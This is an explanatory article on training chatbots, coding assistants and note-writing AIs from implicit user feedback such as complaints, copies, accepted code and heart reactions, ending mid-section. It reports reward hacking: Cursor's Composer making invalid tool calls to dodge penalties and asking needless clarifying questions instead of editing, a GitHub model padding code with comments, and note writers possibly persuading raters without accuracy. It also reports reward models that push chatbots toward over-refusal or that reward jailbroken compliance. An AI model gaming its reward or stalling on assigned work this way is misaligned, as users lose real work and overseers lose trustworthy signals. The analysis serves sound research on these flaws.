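X has put part of the idea into practice. One of the two Grok versions in Community Writer received extra training on what people had previously found helpful, and another customised Grok model was trained to predict whether a note would succeed. Ratings therefore influence how the notes are written and also determine which ones appear, an overlap like the one in OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings. Checking the notes independently of the ratings would require comparing them with the facts.

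Li, De and colleagues warn that a writer trained this way could become good at persuading raters without being accurate, a form of reward hacking they call "helpfulness hacking". A false note can sound neutral and cite several links, and few volunteers will read every source. Li, De and colleagues suggest having one AI criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters can see its weak points. Community Writer has a more limited safeguard for posts with pictures or video, where a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources.

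They also worry that writers will settle on the same bland style because it offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores.

Rater overload is a more immediate problem, because AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can judge them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes that needed more ratings had fewer than ten, so they had almost no chance of appearing. X's allowances and early deletions save raters some time. But deleting a note after three ratings gives its first few raters a lot of influence, even though the deletion model takes their viewpoints into account.

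The proposers also feared that human writers would lose interest. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work and report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But their figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human ones. If Community Writer still produced 52% of helpful notes in September 2026, as it had in June, everybody else produced at most 48% of a total 1.86 times as large, which is at least 11% fewer notes than before. This doesn't show that people are giving up, because AI writers may simply have reached posts first, and the June share may not apply to September.

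More and better AI notes won't necessarily help with truths that one camp rejects. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a newsletter article about an AI writer for US election rumours, reports that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still fail to win over raters. The bot also struggled to find reliable information about very recent events. The hit rate gives developers a reason to avoid divisive subjects, since an accurate note that raters leave undecided lowers it. Community Writer's first model drops posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note, which saves volunteers' time but can also steer the writer away from false claims that one side wants to believe.

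## Chat logs: feedback in what users write and do next

Community Notes depends on volunteers who choose to rate, but most chatbot users never rate an answer. Chang and colleagues point out that people also seldom open the links a chatbot gives them, and that it's unclear what a click on one would mean. But users do thank the chatbot, correct it, rephrase their question, or leave, and researchers have tried to turn these reactions into ratings.

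A message such as "That's wrong" states an opinion outright, but it still counts as implicit feedback because the user writes it to get a better answer rather than to grade the last one.

Much of the research uses two public collections. WildChat holds over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors test models and often try to provoke bad responses.

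### How a language model labels a message

Liu and colleagues, at New York University, sort each message after the first into six types. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe and gets one with beef:

| Type | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | Positive |
| Rephrasing | "Give me a lasagne recipe without meat." | Negative |
| Pointing out a fault | "That isn't vegetarian." | Negative |
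| Pointing out a fault and correcting it | "That isn't vegetarian. Use lentils." | Negative |
| Asking for something missing | "How long does it go in the oven?" | Negative |
| No feedback | "Now suggest a dessert." | Neither |

A million conversations are too many to sort by hand, so researchers have a language model label each one, using definitions of the types and some examples. Definitions vary between projects. *WildFeedback* (2024) lists gratitude, learning something, following the chatbot's advice and joking with it as signs of satisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers messages from programmers, counts an apology in the chatbot's next answer as a sign that the user was unhappy. That rule is risky because a chatbot may apologise when it has done nothing wrong.

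Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations themselves and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Its reported accuracy was 42% at separating feedback from other messages and 55% at separating praise, complaints and other messages. These two accuracy figures can't come from the same set of labels, because merging praise and complaints into one category can't lower accuracy.

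Larger models do better, but checks of this kind compare a model's output with the judgments of researchers who read the same text, not with what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which the users had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer, and the paper tested how well various detectors could pick these out. A detector's score was roughly the share of the messages it flagged that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged from its strictest setting to its loosest. Guessing would score 17.8%.

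GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, and a small model trained for the task scored 33%. So the user's next message contains some evidence of dissatisfaction, but much dissatisfaction doesn't show up there.

When GPT-5.1 was also given the chatbot's previous answer, its score fell to about 20%. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified changes of subject as displeasure. In one case, a user replied to an explanation of a search function with a line of code, and the model wrongly labelled the user dissatisfied. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one helped some detectors, perhaps because annoyed people change how they write. For example, one user wrote only "SHORTER" after asking for an Instagram bio.

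### What users react to

In the conversations that Liu and colleagues read, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, found far less feedback when they had a language model label 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. The model labeled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neither.

Part of the gap comes from the samples. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier dataset of feedback and read only 34 conversations from WildChat. Different definitions also contribute to the gap. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased question as a complaint, while Peng and colleagues told their model to require strong, explicit evidence.

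Most people were complaining about an answer they had received rather than a refusal. The chatbots refused less than 3% of requests in both collections, and refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

Praise was a less reliable signal. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also the most poorly written. Liu and colleagues read them and found that many came from people trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards, who praised it for complying. A company that rewarded every answer followed by praise would therefore reward some of its chatbot's safety failures.

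### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one based on the original request alone and the other based on the request, the first answer and the complaint. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also wrote new answers to requests from 20,000 random conversations. The team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate each set.

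They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench, which come from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
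| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved in every case because it was copying a much better model, so the useful comparison is between the last row and the two above it. Training on answers that took account of the complaint produced the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. The LMSYS data showed the same pattern on WildBench, but taking account of the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

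Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model that has learned to infer unstated preferences may follow clear instructions less closely. A separate test on LMSYS requests supports this. A reward model compared answers written with and without access to the user's complaint. The complaint-based answers won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original request. A request for a shorter answer shows what that user wants, but the next person with the same question may want the detail.

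If so, complaints should be more useful when a model has information about the users who made them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from a similar rewriting method, with the best results when the model also used a description of the user inferred from past chats.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) skips the rewriting. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method goes back over the chatbot's answer and calculates, for each word,

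signal = log P(word, given the request and the objection) − log P(word, given the request alone).

Suppose the model gives "water" a probability of 0.5 without the user's objection in its input and 0.05 with it. The signal is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. The probability of "YES" is roughly the same in both cases, so training changes it little. The method can therefore correct part of an answer, whereas a thumbs-down would penalise all of it. But it depends on the model interpreting the objection correctly.

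When an AI agent carries out a task such as changing a customer's phone plan, a program can often check whether it succeeded. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines that check with the user's next message, which it calls "noisy evidence". In tests with simulated users, most of the improvement came in telecom tasks, where the users' reactions were informative, and performance fell in some other areas.

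### WildReward

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model. They kept English and Chinese conversations and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort users' reactions into five levels:

1. explicit rejection
2. correction of an error
3. neutral or unclear
4. positive engagement
5. explicit satisfaction

They discarded the neutral group, which left about 186,000 labelled answers, and renumbered the other levels from 1 to 4. The reward model, WildReward, estimates the chance that an answer would score above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its reward is

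R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If the three chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The method scores each answer separately, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question, which chat logs rarely contain.

Users sometimes complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for these cases, and it found 572, about 0.3% of the dataset. Before these were corrected, the smaller of their two reward models had learned about refusals almost entirely from people who were annoyed by them. On test questions where a refusal was the right response, it preferred the refusal only 28.5% of the time. With the corrections, this rose to 90.4%.

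On harmless questions, the correction reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred a helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drawback that Peng and colleagues don't discuss. The average of the figures for the two kinds of question still rose from about 63% to 81%, but a chatbot trained on this reward could refuse too often.

The table compares the larger version of WildReward with eight reward models trained mainly on comparisons between answers. Scores are percentages.

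| Test | WildReward | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on two tests, both of which measure whether a model chooses the correct answer. The hard part of RM-Bench checks whether it can do so when length or style favors a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues think WildReward learned this from users' complaints about long, wrong answers. That is plausible, and it would be an advantage over Arena's votes. But WildReward also started from Qwen3, a newer language model than the others used, which may explain some of its lead.

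The number of users mattered as well as the number of labels. When Peng and colleagues trained on datasets of equal size, the one with ten times as many users gave better results.

They also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. During this training, the model kept writing new answers for WildReward to score. When the answers were prepared in advance, the average reached only 58.6. Liu and colleagues trained on prepared answers, which may be one reason their results were weaker, though their models and tests also differed.

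### Does a follow-up question mean satisfaction?

Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and therefore of approval. But people ask follow-up questions both when an answer interests them and when it was confusing or left something out.

The instructions for gpt-oss-120b warn that dissatisfied users often ask follow-up questions, and they require clear approval or excitement, as in "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" But if a message is unclear, the model is allowed to judge the chatbot's answer instead, recording positive engagement if the answer is good and rejection if it is poor. The label is then based on the model's opinion rather than the user's reaction.

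A later step relabels more neutral messages as positive. If a message resembles another within two turns that expressed approval, the answer before it also gets a positive label. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies a total of about 55,000 positive examples, or nearly 30% of the dataset. In the first sample of 10,000 messages, only about one clear judgement in 18 had been positive. Peng and colleagues checked 20 of the relabelled cases and agreed with 18. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 97%, so between roughly 400 and 3,700 of the new labels may be wrong.

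Suppose a student thanks a chatbot for explaining compound interest, reads its next answer, and asks, "So does the bank add the interest every month or every year?" The question is on the same subject as the thank-you, so this step could label that answer a success. The New York University scheme counts the same question as a complaint, because the student is asking for something the answer should have included.

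Other researchers lean towards the second reading. Baidu, a Chinese search company, shows AI-written answers above its search results. In *The Real, the Better* (2024), Jiang, Yan and colleagues at Baidu treat a switch to a similar query as a sign that the answer fell short. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists as one type of failure a conversation in which the user keeps asking and the AI keeps giving much the same answer. Measured by message count, such a conversation would show high engagement.

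*Reading Between the Lines* has a more cautious rule. "Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?" counts as satisfied, since the word "perfect" shows approval, though the question adds little evidence of it. An unrelated question or an error message pasted without comment is labelled "cannot judge".

The relabelled examples helped WildReward on most of Peng and colleagues' tests. Without them, the smaller model's accuracy fell by about 2 points on chat and on mathematics, and by 22 points on proper refusals. Follow-up questions may therefore be a reasonable sign of quality in old logs. But a chatbot trained to attract them could learn to leave something out of each answer so that users have to ask for it. The risk is greater if a company trains directly on whether users continue.

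### Failures that users never mention

Many conversations have no follow-up. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 63% contained just one user message. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than the ones in the logs, and identified failures in about 63,000 of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Even among failed conversations with several messages, the figure was 50%.

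In the most common pattern, the user left, which is as ambiguous as an abandoned web search. In another, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user believed it. That user may well thank the chatbot, and a system that infers satisfaction from text would then record a success.

These figures depend on how a language model labels failures. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels when both worked from the same summary of each conversation, but on only 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof also had newer chatbots answer 2,000 of the requests and found fewer failures. Most of these were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so few objections were possible.

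### Learning from silence

Copying an answer is one of the few things a satisfied user might do without writing anything. Wang and colleagues, whose model of copying appeared in the first section, set out to learn from the answers that nobody copies. They divide all answers into four groups:

| Group | Liked the answer? | Disposed to act? | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
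| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A copied answer must belong to the first group. An uncopied one could belong to any of the other three, so the method estimates how likely each is. Let p be the estimated chance that the user liked the answer, and t the chance that the user was disposed to act. The chance of no copy is 1 − pt, and the chance that a user who didn't copy an answer liked it anyway is

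w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Take two answers that each have a 60% chance of pleasing the user. One gives a fact, and people copy such answers readily, so t = 0.8. The other is small talk, with t = 0.1. If nobody copies them, then

fact: w = 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.52 = 0.23

small talk: w = 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.94 = 0.57.

Silence after the fact is bad news, and it lowers the estimate from 60% to 23%. Silence after small talk means almost nothing.

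The reward model then trains on each uncopied answer as partly liked (weight w) and partly disliked (weight 1 − w), and on each copied answer as fully liked. A second model learns t in the same way, and the weights are recalculated as both models improve.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of rated answers. They hid the ratings, simulated which answers users would act on, and checked how well each method recovered the ratings. The table gives R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

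| Dataset | Silence counts as dislike | Inverse propensity weighting | Four-group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting, the correction from web search, helped little because the version tested still treated silence as dislike. Other methods that allow for hidden approval came closer, with best scores of 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. Removing either part of the new method lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.68 without the positive and passive group and to 0.65 when the method could not learn that some answers invite copying more than others.

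Real logs would be harder to interpret. A copy rate of 10% fits p = 0.5 and t = 0.2 as well as p = 0.2 and t = 0.5, and the formulas treat p and t alike, so they can't be used to tell which one is approval. A search engine can separate the two by changing a result's position on the page, but a chatbot's answer has no position to change. Wang and colleagues also assume that a copy always means approval, though people sometimes copy a bad answer to show it to a friend.

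The method also improved safety. A small chatbot that Wang and colleagues trained with it scored 0.93 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.84 when silence counted as dislike. But the simulated users in that dataset always preferred harmless answers, because their hidden "preference" was a rating of how harmful each answer was. The data would have been very different if it had come from the people who praised chatbots for breaking their own rules.

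### Mouse movements and gaze

Users who write nothing still move the mouse and look at the screen. Chang and colleagues' study of these signals covered 59 workers and 1,336 tasks. Most of the gain in accuracy described in the first section came from the mouse data. Removing gaze data lowered accuracy from 64% to about 63%, while removing mouse data lowered it to 61%.

The team used the predictions to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1-mini graded their answers out of 10. Predictions from text alone improved the answers by 0.12 points, and predictions that also used mouse data improved them by 0.35. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, probably because webcam tracking is noisy.

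The researchers kept no video, but they warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the greater worry for now, since a website can do it without turning on a camera.

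## Coding assistants: learning from accepted and kept suggestions

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor suggest code at the cursor while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key or rejects it by typing something else. Newer assistants also work as agents, which edit whole files and run commands on request.

Programmers accept a coding assistant's suggestions to get their own work done, so acceptance is implicit feedback. It is closer to the user's goal than a click on a search result, because the programmer has put the suggestion to use. The company that runs the assistant can also check later whether the programmer kept the code. Rejections are easier to identify here than in a chat log, where a user who copies nothing may still have liked the answer.

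### Acceptance and perceived productivity

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Copilot's usage data reflected how productive programmers felt. The researchers, all at GitHub, emailed 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records. People rated 12 statements about their productivity on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged each person's answers.

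Acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that people accept, correlated more strongly with this average than any other usage measure did. It was 27% overall. The researchers also checked whether accepted code was unchanged or nearly unchanged after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes. These measures all had weaker correlations, perhaps because programmers soon stop thinking of accepted code as Copilot's.

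The strongest correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's answers. The study also compared people rather than individual suggestions, and it shows that programmers who accept more suggestions tend to feel slightly more productive. It doesn't show which suggestions helped them or whether the code was correct. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring.

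### When a suggestion is worth showing

A bad suggestion distracts the programmer, so an assistant also has to know when to show nothing. Cursor's completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on users' responses. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| User accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
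| User rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore gives a positive average reward when p is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. In general, the threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. Cursor's real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether Tab can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code. According to Jain, an older version of Copilot used a separate model to score each opportunity and showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

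Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive the threshold from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above

p* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it).

Suppose the suggestion appears at once and takes 3 seconds to check. The programmer would need 20 seconds to write the code, or 8 seconds to edit the suggestion. The threshold is then 3 / (20 − 8) = 25%, the same as in Jain's example. If checking takes 9 seconds, the threshold rises to 75%. But time is an incomplete measure. If programmers accept code without reading it, checking takes almost no time, so nearly every suggestion seems worth showing. The formula also leaves out the harm from a bug that appears next month.

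Mozannar and colleagues could not predict checking time well enough to use the full formula, so they instead predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion, using 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. Their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected.

Acceptance also depended on what the programmer was doing at the time. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from about 62% to 84%. A rejection may therefore mean only that the programmer was busy with something else.

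### Training on accepted suggestions

Tab doesn't need a reward model, because users' responses supply the reward directly. The training method requires responses to the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh data. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures come from the company, and Jain doesn't say whether they come from an A/B test. Together, they mean that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions but accepted about the same number as before. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303.

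GitHub has published A/B results for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that predicts the programmer's next change. GitHub trained this model partly with scores from another AI model rather than with live acceptances. The last column below multiplies the two changes, assuming that the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
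|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

A higher acceptance rate can therefore accompany more, fewer or the same number of accepted suggestions.

Acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much each suggestion contributes. Mozannar and colleagues warn that choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can favour fragments over complete pieces of code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with the original Copilot, where a focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase in that measure.

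Counting characters could reward padding. During training, an early version of GitHub's new model produced overlong suggestions with too many comments (notes that don't affect how the code runs). GitHub called this reward hacking and added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

### Cursor's coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live responses. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious faults, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

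In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how precise these small gains are. Counting dissatisfied messages also depends on recognising dissatisfaction in text, which models did poorly in the studies of chat logs.

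Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer, which uses tool calls to read files and run commands. In one, Cursor had originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward favoured them in other cases too, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

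A calculation shows why both tricks worked. Suppose a good edit gets +1 and a bad one −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the edit has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a question or a discarded example carries no penalty. If a broken call gets −1, attempting the edit is better than making a broken call. A reward of zero for doing nothing makes sense for Tab, because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, but it gives an agent a way to avoid a penalty by not doing the job it was told to do.

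Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users want their work done and will object. This argument holds for faults users notice, but Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for much longer.

### Code that users keep without checking

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. About 69% of the data came from Anthropic's Claude Code, so the results are weak evidence about Cursor in particular. Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, a set of changes that a programmer saves to the project's history.

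The researchers also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, before and after each commit. They compared sessions by who wrote the committed code:

| Author of the committed code | Agent's code that reached a commit | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | – | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

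Users kept the largest share of code in the sessions that also produced the most warnings. Baumann and colleagues say the higher share could mean better code or less scrutiny. A reward for kept code would treat both as success. The table doesn't prove that careless acceptance caused the difference, because the sessions also involved different people and projects, and a warning isn't always a real flaw.

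Security was already a concern with earlier assistants. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites a study that found flaws in roughly 40% of Copilot's suggestions for security-sensitive tasks, although later experiments with programmers gave partly conflicting results about the risk.

### What happens to accepted code over time

To follow code for months, researchers use public projects, where contributors submit changes as pull requests and maintainers merge the ones they accept. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, people or agents had changed 28.0% of the lines from agents' pull requests and 34.5% of the lines from humans' pull requests. The two groups did not differ in the first two weeks. The later difference was statistically significant when each pull request counted equally, but not when each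 line counted equally, because a few huge pull requests then dominated the result.

Code survival, like a chatbot user's silence, is an ambiguous signal. Code may remain unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has found the fault. Rahman and colleagues therefore looked at why later commits changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed code written by agents and 32.5% of those that changed code written by humans, which was not a clear difference.

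Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a larger gap between agents' and humans' code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' code was about as likely to change overall as humans' code, but corrections, mostly bug fixes, changed it at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines. Agents' code also had 1.51 times as many high-severity Semgrep warnings per line. A company that looked only at whether code survived would miss these differences.

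The disagreement about bug fixes partly reflects how researchers identify them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran several studies' methods on their own data and found that Xia and Miller's result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Xia and Miller's classifier had agreed closely with a person on 100 commits, so their result is plausible but not settled. The security result doesn't depend on this classification, and Baumann and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, though they used the same scanning program.

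In 88 survival analyses, Rahman and colleagues also found that the result for Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision, could depend on the method of analysis. Devin's code changed sooner than humans' code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for similarities between lines in the same project. For the more closely supervised agents, mainly Copilot, the choice of method usually changed only the size of the difference.

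Reviewing code before merging it may help. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-point increase in the percentage of pull requests a project merged without review, agents' code changed about 6% more often relative to humans' code. But this is a correlation, and it explains little of the large variation between projects.

Accepted code can also make later work harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), AI agents usually solved fewer tasks when they built on another agent's code than when they built on human code, with drops of up to 13.1%. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an independent study of Cursor, found that projects that adopted it added about 1.84 times as many lines as the baseline, but their code became about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects. The study estimates that a threefold increase in complexity would cancel out the gain in speed.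 It did not measure the effect of training Tab or Composer on live responses, so the evidence for that training still comes from Cursor.

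## Meta's chatbots: training on heart reactions and on engagement

Meta has published two accounts of how it trains chatbots on feedback from the public. The first covers Meta AI, a general assistant that the company trained to attract heart reactions. The second covers the invented characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta trained with the stated goal of getting people to use the product more.

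### Why Meta chose hearts

For Meta AI, Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret as approval and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that checks come later.

To check the link with satisfaction, they compared the ratings people gave on their first day with whether those people were active again between days 8 and 14. They adjusted for how much each person had used the assistant on the first day. The table shows how the odds of returning differed when the share of messages with a given rating was 10 percentage points higher:

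| Rating on the first day | Odds of returning |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 30% of users normally return, an 8% increase in the odds raises that share to 31.6%.

This is weak support for training on hearts. People who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case increasing hearts would not make anyone return. The link is also small at realistic heart rates. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. Meta's most successful training run raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points. By the same formula, that would raise the share of returning users from 30% to about 30.005%.

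### Predicting hearts

Only about 1 in 1,000 messages got a heart, so a reward model could be 99.9% accurate on random messages by always predicting no heart. The team therefore built a dataset of a million messages in which 100,000 had hearts. They used it to train a small version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, to estimate the chance of a heart from the message and up to ten turns of conversation. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the model had an 85% chance of scoring a message with a heart above one without.

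That test compares messages from different conversations, whereas training a chatbot requires comparing different answers to the same message. Han and colleagues studied this using a public dataset where annotators had chosen between pairs of answers. They discarded one answer from each pair, trained a reward model on the rest, and found that it was only 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than a model trained on full pairs. But those annotators had seen both answers, while users who give hearts have seen only one and also have habits about when to give them.

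The team knew of two faults in the reward model. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, and removing suspect examples barely helped. The model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The average predicted chance of a heart did predict how popular a new version of the assistant would be. The team gave ten past versions the same 10,000 prompts, calculated this average for each, and compared the averages with changes in the real heart rate during A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even 0.80 would be useful. The team suggests using the average, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop releases that users would like less.

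However, the team had not trained any of the ten versions directly to attract hearts, so the correlation may not hold for versions trained to raise the score.

### What the live test found

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama model, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both fitted to annotators' judgements. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team used the highest-scoring one to update it. They then assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

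| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase comes to 280 extra hearts per million prompts, with a 95% interval of 187 to 374. For the version with the smaller weight, the interval runs from 7 to 187, so its true gain could be close to zero. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

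Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the smaller weight and 16% for the larger one. These percentages are hard to interpret because helpfulness is measured with a Bradley–Terry score, like Arena's, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. If two answers differ by 0.25 points, annotators should prefer the better one about 56% of the time, and if they differ by 0.07 points, about 52%. The loss is therefore modest for any one answer, but it is an average over all the test prompts, while the gain is one extra heart in about 3,600 prompts.

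The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, although their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which were already among the uses where people gave them most often.

### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

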